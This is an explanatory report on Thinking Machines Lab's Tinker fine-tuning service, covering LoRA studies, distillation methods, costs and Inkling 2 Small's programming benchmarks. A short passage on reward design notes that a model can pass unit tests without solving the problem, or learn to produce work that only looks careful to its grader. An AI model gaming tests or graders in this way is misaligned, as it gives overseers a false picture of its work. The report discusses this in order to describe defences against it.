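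The contract offers little protection if the service performs worse than that. The lab provides the service "as is" and does not guarantee uninterrupted access. With exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence, its liability is limited to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater, and it does not cover lost profits, such as those from a product launch missed because of an outage. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

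### Renting GPUs instead

Customers who rent GPUs and run open-source training software have the most control. They can use any open-weight model, keep it for as long as they like, and train all its weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

For small models, renting is also cheaper. Huynh estimates that an Nvidia A100 GPU rented at $1.30 an hour can train an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 14 million tokens an hour. The 60-million-token run would take a little over four hours and cost about $5.60, compared with $26 on Tinker. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, and the estimate assumes the customer's code already works and keeps the GPU busy. A rented GPU costs the same when it sits idle, whereas Tinker charges only for tokens, so Huynh recommends renting only if the GPU is busy at least 40–50% of the time. The estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model implies a lower threshold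 of slightly over a fifth.

However, the saving is only about $21, which would not pay for many minutes of an engineer's time. The saving becomes worthwhile for a company that repeats the run every day.

Tinker has the advantage with the largest models. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 70 of those A100s before training started, and renting them would cost $91 an hour, including time spent debugging. Open-source libraries such as DeepSpeed help spread the work across GPUs, but as *Fine-Tuning Simplified* points out, users still have to request the machines and manage the configuration files. Even Huynh, who has a reason to favour renting, recommends Tinker for very large mixture-of-experts models.

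### Other training services and closed models

Amazon's SageMaker runs reinforcement learning (RL) jobs in which a model works through a task over several turns. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, customers can have the output written to their own Amazon storage and encrypted with keys they manage. That would appeal to a company that already keeps its data there and doesn't want to send it to a young start-up. Baseten, which hosts AI models for other businesses, announces Loops, a "training SDK for frontier RL" (an SDK is a software kit for programmers), in a banner above its *Cache token pricing now available for Model APIs*. Loops sounds closer to Tinker because it is also for people who write their own code. To compare prices fairly, a buyer would need a quote from each company for the same run on the same model.

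Fine-tuning a closed model, if its maker offers this, can give the customer a stronger starting point, because the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. But the customer has less control over training and depends on the maker to keep the model running. In June 2026 OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would withdraw some of its older image models, according to its *Deprecations*. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

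Tinker's customers may get less notice than that, but they can download their adapter and keep using it elsewhere.

### Copies of Tinker's interface

Customers who leave Tinker may not have to rewrite their training code. In February 2026, Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced that SkyRL, an open-source training library, could run any Tinker script on the user's own GPUs "with zero code changes". Huynh's July 2026 warning that code written for Tinker's four functions would need rewriting to run elsewhere was therefore too pessimistic.

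SkyRL released its first open version of the software behind Tinker's interface on 6 October 2025, five days after Tinker's launch, and was still publishing new training recipes in September 2026. gke-labs' *OpenRL* also accepts Tinker's commands, on a single machine or a cluster, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how to point a Tinker script at a server on the user's own computer.

These copies greatly reduce lock-in, because a company can develop a training loop on Tinker and move it later if prices rise or the lab drops a model. But the customer then has to rent the GPUs and keep them running. A reinforcement learning example by Moritz and Griggs uses eight H100s, which are Nvidia GPUs more powerful than the A100. The copies also need updating as Tinker changes. The lab recently added Dimuon, its own method for calculating weight updates, and a loop that relies on it will run only on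 copies that have added it too.

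## What experiments show about Tinker's training methods

If LoRA adapters learn less than full fine-tuning does, Tinker's customers get a weaker model than they could have trained on rented GPUs. Experiments on small models mostly favour LoRA, especially for reinforcement learning. But in supervised training on code, low-rank adapters did much worse than full fine-tuning in at least one careful study.

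### The lab's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning

Just before Tinker's launch, Thinking Machines Lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, by its co-founder John Schulman. The study compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The supervised tests used Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and OpenThoughts3, which contains long worked reasoning. The lab trained each model on the examples once. It tried a range of learning rates for every combination and kept the best, because LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and using the same rate for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

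The lab scored the models by log loss, the quantity that supervised training reduces. Log loss is less noisy than a test score, but it doesn't measure whether a generated program works.

High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. The lab attributes this to the limited capacity of small adapters. It cites earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. On those figures, a rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which has roughly 90 million parameters of its own, could store about 180 million tokens. The 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens priced earlier total only 20 million. This is a rough guide, since the 2-bit figure is the most a network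 can store after very long training, and the lab says it can't yet predict accurately when LoRA will start to lag.

LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap grew with the batch size, and a higher rank didn't narrow it. Both methods did best with small batches, so customers can usually avoid the problem.

The choice of layers mattered more. Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapting only the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The lab got better results from adapting the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's parameters. Adapters of about 250 million parameters on the attention layers did worse than adapters of about 240 million on the MLP layers, so size doesn't explain the difference.

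### Why reinforcement learning can work at rank 1

For reinforcement learning, the lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on math problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. Training at rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. At that rank, the update to each adapted matrix depends on only one combination of the matrix's inputs.

The lab had expected this because reinforcement learning supplies so little information. The model writes each attempt itself, so the only new information it receives is the score. A pass or fail carries at most 1 bit, however long the attempt. More generally, if the advantage can take B different values, an attempt conveys at most log₂ B bits. The MATH run made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so its roughly 320,000 attempts supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model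 has about 3 million parameters. A supervised dataset of 320,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, could supply about 1,000 times as much information.

This argument limits how much a model can learn from the scores, but it does not prove that a rank-1 adapter can make the necessary change. A single bit could, in principle, favour a change that no rank-1 matrix can express. Experiments have to test whether rank-1 adapters are enough, and the lab's were all on mathematics. In a harder test, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, with answers capped at 8,192 tokens. Training again progressed almost identically with different ranks and with full fine-tuning, including on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that the model had not trained on. In November 2025 Thinking Machines Lab invited outsiders to check the information estimate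 directly by using reinforcement learning to teach a model a random sequence of numbers.

### The earlier finding that LoRA lags on code

A year before the lab's study, Biderman, Portes and colleagues at Columbia University and the software company Databricks had reached a less favourable conclusion in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. They measured programming ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems in which the model must write programs that pass tests.

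When the model was trained on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, rank made a large difference. After four passes over the data, the model solved 35.8% of the problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. At rank 256 it solved 49.8%, about the same as the 49.7% it solved with full fine-tuning after eight passes. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommended rank 256 for code, if memory allows. Tinker's default rank is 32, between the two ranks that scored lower.

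The team also trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code. Even at rank 256, LoRA scored 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. It needed all 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning's result after 4 billion.

### How much the setups explain

The raw-code result fits the lab's account. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and could store around 1.3 billion bits, far less information than 20 billion tokens might contain. Few Tinker customers will train on that much text, which would cost $30,000 even on Inkling 2 Small.

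The two studies also agree where their data were most similar. Biderman and colleagues ran a further test on an earlier version of the Tulu collection, in which even low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, school mathematics and general knowledge.

The result on programming questions is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, a rank-64 adapter could store about 320 million bits, more than four times what 73 million tokens should require. It still scored 8 percentage points lower on HumanEval, or about 13 problems. Perhaps real training uses an adapter's capacity much less efficiently than the estimate assumes, or perhaps HumanEval reveals weaknesses that don't show up in log loss. The lab did not run a test that would distinguish these explanations.

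Results also conflict on the scaling constant α. The lab found no better setting than its usual 32, but Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256, an α of 512 did much better than 32 at every learning rate they tried. A customer who raises the rank for a programming task but leaves α at 32 may miss part of the benefit.

Later work suggests that rank may matter less for code than Biderman and colleagues found. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also trained Llama-2-7B to write code. At rank 8 and the smaller of two batch sizes, the score ranged from 27.2 to 36.1 across learning rates, except at the highest, where it dropped to zero. Ranks 8, 32 and 128 scored 36.1, 37.7 and 37.6, each at its best learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) trained models on 100,000 programming examples and found that only two LoRA variants beat plain LoRA on HumanEval, both narrowly. Many of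 the others had looked better only at learning rates too low for plain LoRA.

These experiments compare forms of LoRA with each other, so they can't show that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on code. One outside group, mlsquare, repeated the lab's main comparison. According to its *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B in both supervised and reinforcement learning, with the same tenfold difference in learning rate. The supervised test used only 6,400 examples, a dataset small enough to be an easy case for LoRA by the lab's reasoning.

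So for supervised training on code, it makes sense to try a higher rank and several learning rates and compare the results on held-out programming tasks. The extra runs cost little compared with the loss from deploying a model that is 8 points worse than it could have been.

### Independent tests of LoRA in reinforcement learning

The most informative outside test of the lab's reinforcement learning claim supports half of it. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026), of Bahçeşehir University in Istanbul, trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems at eight ranks. They used the same batch size, number of attempts per problem and learning-rate schedule at every rank, and set α to 32, as the lab does.

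| LoRA rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Rank 1 did as well as any other rank, as the lab's argument predicts. But training broke down at rank 128, which the lab had used without trouble on the same base model and a broader selection from the same collection. Larger batches did not help. In two separate sets of runs, training at rank 64 worked with a batch size of 64 but collapsed with batch sizes of 128 and 256.

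Kazakov and Javat attribute the conflict with the lab's result to the combined effect of batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and other training choices. For example, the lab held the learning rate constant during each run, but Kazakov and Javat used a declining rate because constant rates made all of their methods collapse at their usual batch size. The lab had also picked the best learning rate for each rank. Its result therefore shows that high ranks can work in reinforcement learning, while Kazakov and Javat's shows that a recipe that works at low rank may fail badly at high rank.

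QuanTA, an adapter with a different mathematical structure, outperformed LoRA in the test, reaching 84.0%. On two other 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Apertus, neither method got above 4%. These models may have solved so few of the hard problems at the start that training had hardly any successes to reinforce.

*SRPO* (2026) tested LoRA with a method in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and learns from the reflections. At rank 128, LoRA reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, a gap of less than one of the competition's 30 problems.

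A Tinker customer may therefore need a high LoRA rank to imitate example programs but only a low one to learn from tests. But none of these reinforcement learning studies compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code, and the cookbook's DeepCoder run didn't include a fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

### Applying the LoRA results to larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The only mixture-of-experts model the lab names in its study has 30 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest model on Tinker, has more than 90 times as many.

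There are reasons to expect LoRA to work at least as well on a larger model. A larger model has bigger matrices, so an adapter of the same rank has more parameters, while the customer's dataset stays the same size. The rule that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning also held across 14 Llama and Qwen models, with a best estimate of 9.8 times.

In its study, the lab gave each expert in mixture-of-experts models its own adapter and divided the total rank by the number of experts active at once. With eight active, a nominal rank of 32 leaves each expert with a rank of 4. The lab says the best way to adapt experts is still an open question. Biderman and colleagues also left the effect of model size to future work, so customers who fine-tune the largest models are relying on a plausible extrapolation from these experiments.

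### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation scores each token of an answer, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole answer one score. The model in training, called the *student*, writes an answer, and a *teacher*, usually a stronger model, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own answers, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which a perfect example answer would not contain.

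Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) implements this with a small change to the reinforcement learning loop. The loop replaces the advantage of the whole answer with a separate advantage for each token:

Aₜ = log p_teacher(xₜ) − log q(xₜ)

Here q is again the probability that the student gave the token when writing it. Suppose the student writes `day < last` in the shop's sales function, having given `<` a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.5, so training pushes the student strongly away from that token. If both models give the token the same probability, the advantage is zero. This training reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how much the student's token probabilities differ from the teacher's.

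The scores depend on how predictable each token is from the text before it, not simply on whether it is right. In one of the lab's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but it did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from that reasoning.

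For its main experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on example answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with supervised training alone would have taken 2 million prompts in total. By that estimate, distillation used 9 times less computation if the example answers already existed, and about 30 times less if a teacher model had to write them. Both savings depend on an extrapolated curve, because nobody ran the longer supervised training.

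Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many.

The lab also made a more closely controlled comparison, using Qwen3-8B-Base and rank 128 for both methods. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used that copy as the teacher for a fresh one. The second copy matched the teacher in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation, excluding the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation is an efficient way to pass on an ability that some model already has, but a company whose task no available model does well would still need reinforcement learning or human examples.

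LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning when its rank is low. In these experiments, LoRA at rank 32 trailed by 13% after the large supervised stage and by 6% after distillation. The current version of the recipe, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Distillation*, uses rank 128. It raises Qwen3.5-9B-Base's score on AIME 2024 from about 65% to 76.7%, with the finished Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher.

For larger models, the lab has published software but little evidence. The same page gives a command for distilling Kimi K2.6 on tasks that involve running commands in a sandbox, but no results. The command uses Kimi K2.6 as both student and teacher. Since a new adapter doesn't change a model's output, the student would already match the teacher at the start, and the customer would have to substitute a better teacher to gain anything.

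### Learning new material without forgetting the old

Fine-tuning can damage abilities a model already had. The lab measured this damage when it trained Qwen3-8B on the lab's internal documents, then used on-policy distillation to repair it. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts were general chat requests unrelated to the documents.

| Stage | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
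|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

LoRA alone does not reliably prevent such losses. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after training on code. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the same even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, but at high learning rates, LoRA could forget more. When the lab tested LoRA on its documents, the model learned less of the new material and still lost some ability to follow instructions.

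Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) is meant to avoid the damage. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues at MIT, with a collaborator at ETH Zurich, present the method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). It needs example answers but no stronger model, because the same model serves as both teacher and student. The student is given only the question and writes its own response, while the teacher is also given an expert's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The student thus learns to respond as the model would if it had been given the example, in wording close to its own.

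This works only if the example makes the model a good teacher. The researchers checked this on ToolAlpaca, a test in which a model reads a software tool's description and a user's request and must produce the correct command. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks they checked without help, and all of them when shown an expert answer.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.9% on tool use before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised training and 70.6% after SDFT. Both methods used the same demonstrations and trained all the weights. The researchers tuned the settings for each method and generally averaged results over three runs. The average score on six general tests fell from 65.5% to 56.0% after supervised training, but only to 65.4% after SDFT. On HumanEval, one of the six, the score fell from 65.8% to 50.0% after supervised training and rose to 68.3% after SDFT.

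Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the lab's repair method, on-policy distillation, on the supervised model. It brought the general average back to 63.7% and left tool use at 63.1%. This is outside evidence that the method can restore lost abilities, though it did not restore them completely here. SDFT scored higher on both measures, but it used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and took four times as long.

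Thinking Machines Lab featured the 42.9, 63.2 and 70.6 figures in its anniversary review, but its own check found a smaller advantage for self-distillation over supervised training. For its cookbook recipe *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, the lab ran the MIT team's code on the same model, again training all the weights. Supervised training scored 66.0% on tool use, and four versions of SDFT scored between 67.0% and 69.1%. These percentages correspond to a 97-question test, so SDFT led by one to three questions. The main difference from the published result is that supervised training scored higher.

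The lab next used LoRA on Tinker to train a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, first on tool use and then on science questions. Tool-use training at a learning rate of 0.0005 gave tool-use scores of 67.0% with supervised training and 66.0% with SDFT. The science score fell from 46.4% to 29.2% with supervised training but was almost unchanged, at 46.6%, with SDFT. This is the strongest evidence that SDFT's protection also works with LoRA and on a larger model.

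After the science training, however, the supervised model was slightly ahead on science and 6 points ahead on tool use. At twice the learning rate, both models lost much of their tool-use ability, with the supervised model falling to 8.2% and the SDFT model to 35.1%. The lab describes SDFT's retention as robust across learning rates but cites only the two lower ones. The highest rate is within the range the lab recommends for LoRA.

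Larger models should make better teachers, because they are better at learning from an example in the prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with supervised training, but a 7-billion model did 4 points better and a 14-billion model 7 points better. The evidence conflicts for models that reason at length before answering, as many newer ones do. SDFT raised the medical score of one such model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 31.2% to 43.7%, while supervised training on the same short answers lowered it to 23.5%. The lab warns that its recipe will probably work poorly on the long-thinking Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models unless customers regenerate the example answers for them. *iSDFT* (2026), which proposes a modified version of the method, also cites concerns that this kind of self-distillation can weaken reasoning. The largest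 model in the MIT and Tinker experiments had 35 billion parameters, so a customer with a trillion-parameter reasoning model would have to test SDFT on it first.

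## The November 2026 update for programming and its test results

A fine-tuned model's programming ability depends partly on the model the customer started with. Inkling 2 Small is much better at difficult programming tasks than Thinking Machines Lab's earlier models. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model also available for training on Tinker, beats it on most of the lab's own programming tests.

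### A new model, not a new version of Tinker

The update is the model itself, which customers fine-tune with the same functions as any other model on Tinker. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, explains that the training takes place on Tinker. But its headline describes a new model that lets users train AI themselves, so somebody who read only the headline could mistake the release for a new training product. Tinker had already let customers train other companies' models for more than a year.

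Tinker's own programming features are separate from the release. They include the cookbook's programming recipes and a beta endpoint, an address to which other programs can send requests in the format of Anthropic's API. The endpoint also lets models use tools, so in principle a coding agent written for Anthropic's Claude models could run on a model hosted by Tinker.

This endpoint, which the lab intends for testing and light internal use, doesn't support prompt caching. That is a drawback for coding agents, which resend much of the same text at every step. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* lists Tinker's price for cached input as $0.03 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price.

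Unsloth, which makes software for compressing and training models, says Inkling 2 Small had "lots of RL specifically designed for coding tasks". That fits the lab's account, though the lab also reports gains in vision, reasoning and office work.

### Size and design

Inkling 2 Small is a large model despite its name. It has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, according to Park (2026) in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, a detailed Korean review of the release. The lab describes the new model as one of a range of sizes, so "Small" presumably means small compared with larger models still to come.

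Each token passes through 8 of the model's 384 experts. Inkling-Small selects six of its 256 experts for each token and has two more shared experts that process every token. Total parameters rose by 115%, but active parameters rose by only 42%, to 17 billion, so the model can store considerably more without a matching rise in computation.

The model accepts up to a million tokens of text and images at once and writes text. Users can adjust its *effort*, which controls how much it reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally improves the result, but customers pay for every token of it.

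### How the lab trained it to program

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. In the earlier sales-function example, the model wrote one short program and the tests scored it. In a long task, a model might have to find the cause of a fault in a large codebase, edit several files, run the tests, read the errors and try again. The lab says it also improved the quality of its synthetic coding data (tasks and examples generated by software rather than by people).

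The model worked on these tasks in several *agent harnesses*, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and work in many steps. Harnesses differ in their tools and required formats. For example, one may require the model to rewrite a whole file, while another accepts only the changed lines. A model trained in only one harness may make mistakes in another even when it understands the bug. When Thinking Machines Lab trained the original Inkling, it also randomised the set of tools and how the harness described them, so that the model would not depend on any particular set.

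On long tasks, the record of files, commands and errors can grow longer than the model can take in. The harness then has to compact it, for example by replacing the early steps with a summary. A model that loses track after a summary may repeat a fix it has already tried. The lab trained Inkling 2 Small with several compaction strategies.

The lab also changed the reward. A model can pass unit tests without properly solving the problem, so for many tasks the lab added a grader that judged the model's approach as well as whether the code passed. The grader is an agent that works through the evidence in steps before giving a score.

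This kind of grader can make mistakes too, and the model in training could learn to produce work that only looks careful. Requiring the code to pass tests as well makes the grader's mistakes harder to exploit. Tinker's customers can build a similar reward, but running an agent to grade every attempt would add to the cost.

Finally, the lab tried early checkpoints on real programming work by offering them through OpenCode, a harness for coding agents, under the name Fledge-Alpha. Real users give vaguer instructions than test designers do and have messier projects. According to the lab, the finished model follows instructions better than Inkling, considers changes more carefully and checks its work without being asked.

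The lab trained these skills together with others in what it calls a large, unified reinforcement learning run, with attempts of up to 256,000 tokens, according to TrustList. It also made the earlier general training more efficient. The test scores therefore reflect the whole process, and nobody can tell from them how much the new grader or the variety of harnesses contributed.

### Programming scores against other open models

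The lab compared Inkling 2 Small with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark Open. The table gives the scores as percentages, and a dash means the lab listed no score.

| Test | What the model has to do | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode v2.0 | Very difficult programming tasks | 25.4 | 28.5 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 7.6 |
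| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 72.1 | 77.0 | 68.5 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| SWEBench Pro v2 (Hard) | Changes to existing codebases | 86.3 | – | 88.2 | – | 82.4 |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | Building a web application from a description | 81.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| PostTrainBench v1.2 | Improving a small language model by training it | 31.9 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 36.8 | – |
| Terminal Bench Science v0.1 | Scientific work through typed commands | 5.7 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

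Inkling 2 Small leads on none of these tests, but it comes second on four and third on two. DeepSeek's model beats it on four of the five tests for which both have scores, while Inkling 2 Small scores 1.4 points higher on the fifth, PostTrainBench. Inkling 2 Small's clearest advantage over the other models is on FrontierCode, where it scores 8 points above Kimi K3 and more than three times as high as Muse Spark Open.

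Some of the score gaps are tiny. SWEBench Pro v2 Hard has only 51 tasks, according to Thinking Machines Lab, so 86.3% means 44 solved tasks and Kimi K3's 88.2% means 45. Kimi K3 leads by one task, which could easily be luck.

That test also seems too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini scored 77.9% on the hard set, or about 40 of the 51 tasks. Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Inkling 2 Small, but solved only about four fewer tasks. DeepSWE is much more useful for choosing between them, since Mini scores 48.2% on it and Small scores 72.1%.

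The short table in the announcement also leaves out some weaker results. Park found 17 more rows in the model card, the longer technical document published with the model. They include SWEBench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects, and Terminal Bench v4.0, in which the model completes jobs by typing commands. Inkling 2 Small scored 82.2% on SWEBench Verified and 13.1% on Terminal Bench, behind the GLM and DeepSeek models on both. This is mild selective reporting, since the lab published these figures in the model card and its short table includes two tests on which the model came third. Still, a company whose agents mostly install software and run servers should look at the model card first.

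### Writing fast code for GPUs

The lab also tested models on *kernels*, the small programs that run calculations on a GPU. Their speed largely determines how much computing an AI company gets from its hardware. The test, PMPP-Hard, has 69 tasks and a 10-hour time limit, and each model made four independent attempts. The comparison includes leading closed models.

| Model | Average tasks solved (of 69) |
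|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.25 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 54.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 50.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 42 |

Thinking Machines Lab also measured the area under each model's curve of solved tasks over time, which gives more credit for early solutions. Inkling 2 Small scored 494 task-hours and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 500, although Opus had solved almost six more tasks by the end. These totals imply that Inkling 2 Small's solutions came an average of about 54 minutes after the start, compared with an hour and 40 minutes for Opus and 13 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. Opus may simply have spent its later hours on difficult tasks that Inkling 2 Small never solved.

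The models also differ in reliability. GPT-6 Astra solved the same 63 tasks in all four attempts, while DeepSeek's model solved 55.25 on average but 62 at least once. For a model like DeepSeek's, running each task several times and keeping the fastest correct kernel would recover much of the difference. This inconsistency is also a good sign for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

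### Outside scores, token use and cost

The testing company Artificial Analysis, which also examined Inkling 2 Mini, reports the same results on two of these tests, rounded to the nearest percent. According to its *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model scored 25% on FrontierCode and 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its medium effort setting, scored 11% on FrontierCode and 30% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The two models evidently have different strengths, so a buyer would learn little about either from an average across programming tests.

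The company also tested whether models can create visual content. In AA-3D they create interactive 3D scenes, and in Code2Video-AA they write code that produces a video. Inkling 2 Small scored above Gemini 3.8 Flash and below Claude Sonnet 5.5 on both tests. These results are useful because companies naturally publish their best demonstrations, and the lab's announcement relies heavily on demonstrations of this kind, including a city-building game and an emulated PC that starts Linux.

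Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and DeepSeek's model scored about 33. The table shows what the index tasks cost at the prices the company used.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 150,000 | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 31 | 99,000 | $7.77 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 |
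| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 110,000 | $3.53 |
| Inkling-Small | 13 | 37,000 | $0.20 |

Inkling 2 Small is cheap because its price per token is low, even though it wrote about 50% more tokens than Gemini 3.8 Flash to reach the same score. It wrote nearly five times as many as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost $10.02 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.15 per task, about an eighth as much as Inkling 2 Small, and Artificial Analysis gives it a score of 28, three points lower. A company that doesn't need to train the model or hold its weights would have to value those three points highly to choose Inkling 2 Small.

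Output accounts for only 15 cents of the $1.18 (150,000 tokens at $1.00 per million), so roughly a dollar must go on text that the model reads. An agent reads files, test results and its own earlier steps, often many times over. Cost estimates based on the output price alone will be far too low.

Long answers raise costs even more in reinforcement learning. If attempts averaged 150,000 tokens, generating 1,000 of them would cost $150. Training on them would cost another $450, because they would fit only in the version for long examples, which costs $3.00 per million tokens. A customer planning a run on Inkling 2 Small with as many attempts as the cookbook's DeepCoder run would need to choose short tasks or lower the effort.

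Prices per token are also hard to compare when models split text differently. Park found that Inkling 2 Small needs about 31% more tokens than Inkling-Small for the same Korean text. After accounting for this, processing Korean input and generating Korean output on Tinker still cost less than with the older model, but training costs more. Customers who work in other languages can count the tokens in a sample of their own data before starting a run.

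### What changed since the July models

The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* gave July index scores of 41 for Inkling and 40 for Inkling-Small. Those scores came from an earlier version of the index, so they can't be compared directly with the new model's 31. On the version used for the new model, Inkling-Small scores 13, which is 18 points lower.

NVIDIA lists a SWEBench Verified score of 77.6% for Inkling at close to its maximum effort, compared with 82.2% for Inkling 2 Small. The test has 500 tasks, so the newer model solved about 23 more. That is a modest gain, but Inkling's high score left little room for a large one. On FrontierCode, Inkling-Small scored 5% and Inkling 2 Small scored 25%.

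Artificial Analysis reports that Inkling 2 Small also scored higher than the original Inkling on 3D scenes, by 438 Elo points, and on videos, by 553. Elo ratings are based on comparisons of models' work in pairs. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 438 points means winning about 93% of the comparisons.

The July model was already respectable at smaller jobs. On Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them, Thinking Machines Lab reported a rating of 1257 for Inkling. That was 18 points below the open-weight GLM 5.2 and 76 below the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. Together, these results suggest that the lab's models improved most on long and difficult work. Training on long tasks would be expected to have this effect, but the new model's better general training probably helped too.

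In exchange, customers lost audio input, which the lab acknowledges is a limitation. Inkling 2 Small also processes images through a separate component with 292 million parameters, whereas the earlier models fed images almost directly into the main network. Park notes that the lab has not explained the change.

Another weakness is factual knowledge, which improved much less than programming did. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions, the new model answered 34% correctly, up only slightly from 32% for Inkling-Small. The hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%, mainly because the new model more often declined to answer. Programmers who ask about an obscure library are therefore more likely to be told that the model has no answer, but hardly more likely to get the right one.

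### Why a model that does not lead can suit fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a model cares about its results after training, and training may change how the models rank. The starting level still matters, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model makes eight attempts at each task, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, all eight fail on 66% of the tasks. That figure drops to 10% when the chance of success is 25%, and to 7% when it is 28.5%.

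These percentages correspond to the FrontierCode scores of Inkling-Small, Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so more groups would fail completely than this calculation suggests. But it shows why the improvement from Inkling-Small to Inkling 2 Small matters a great deal for training, while the remaining gap to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matters very little. If a customer trained Inkling-Small on tasks this hard, the model would learn nothing from most of the attempts the customer paid for.

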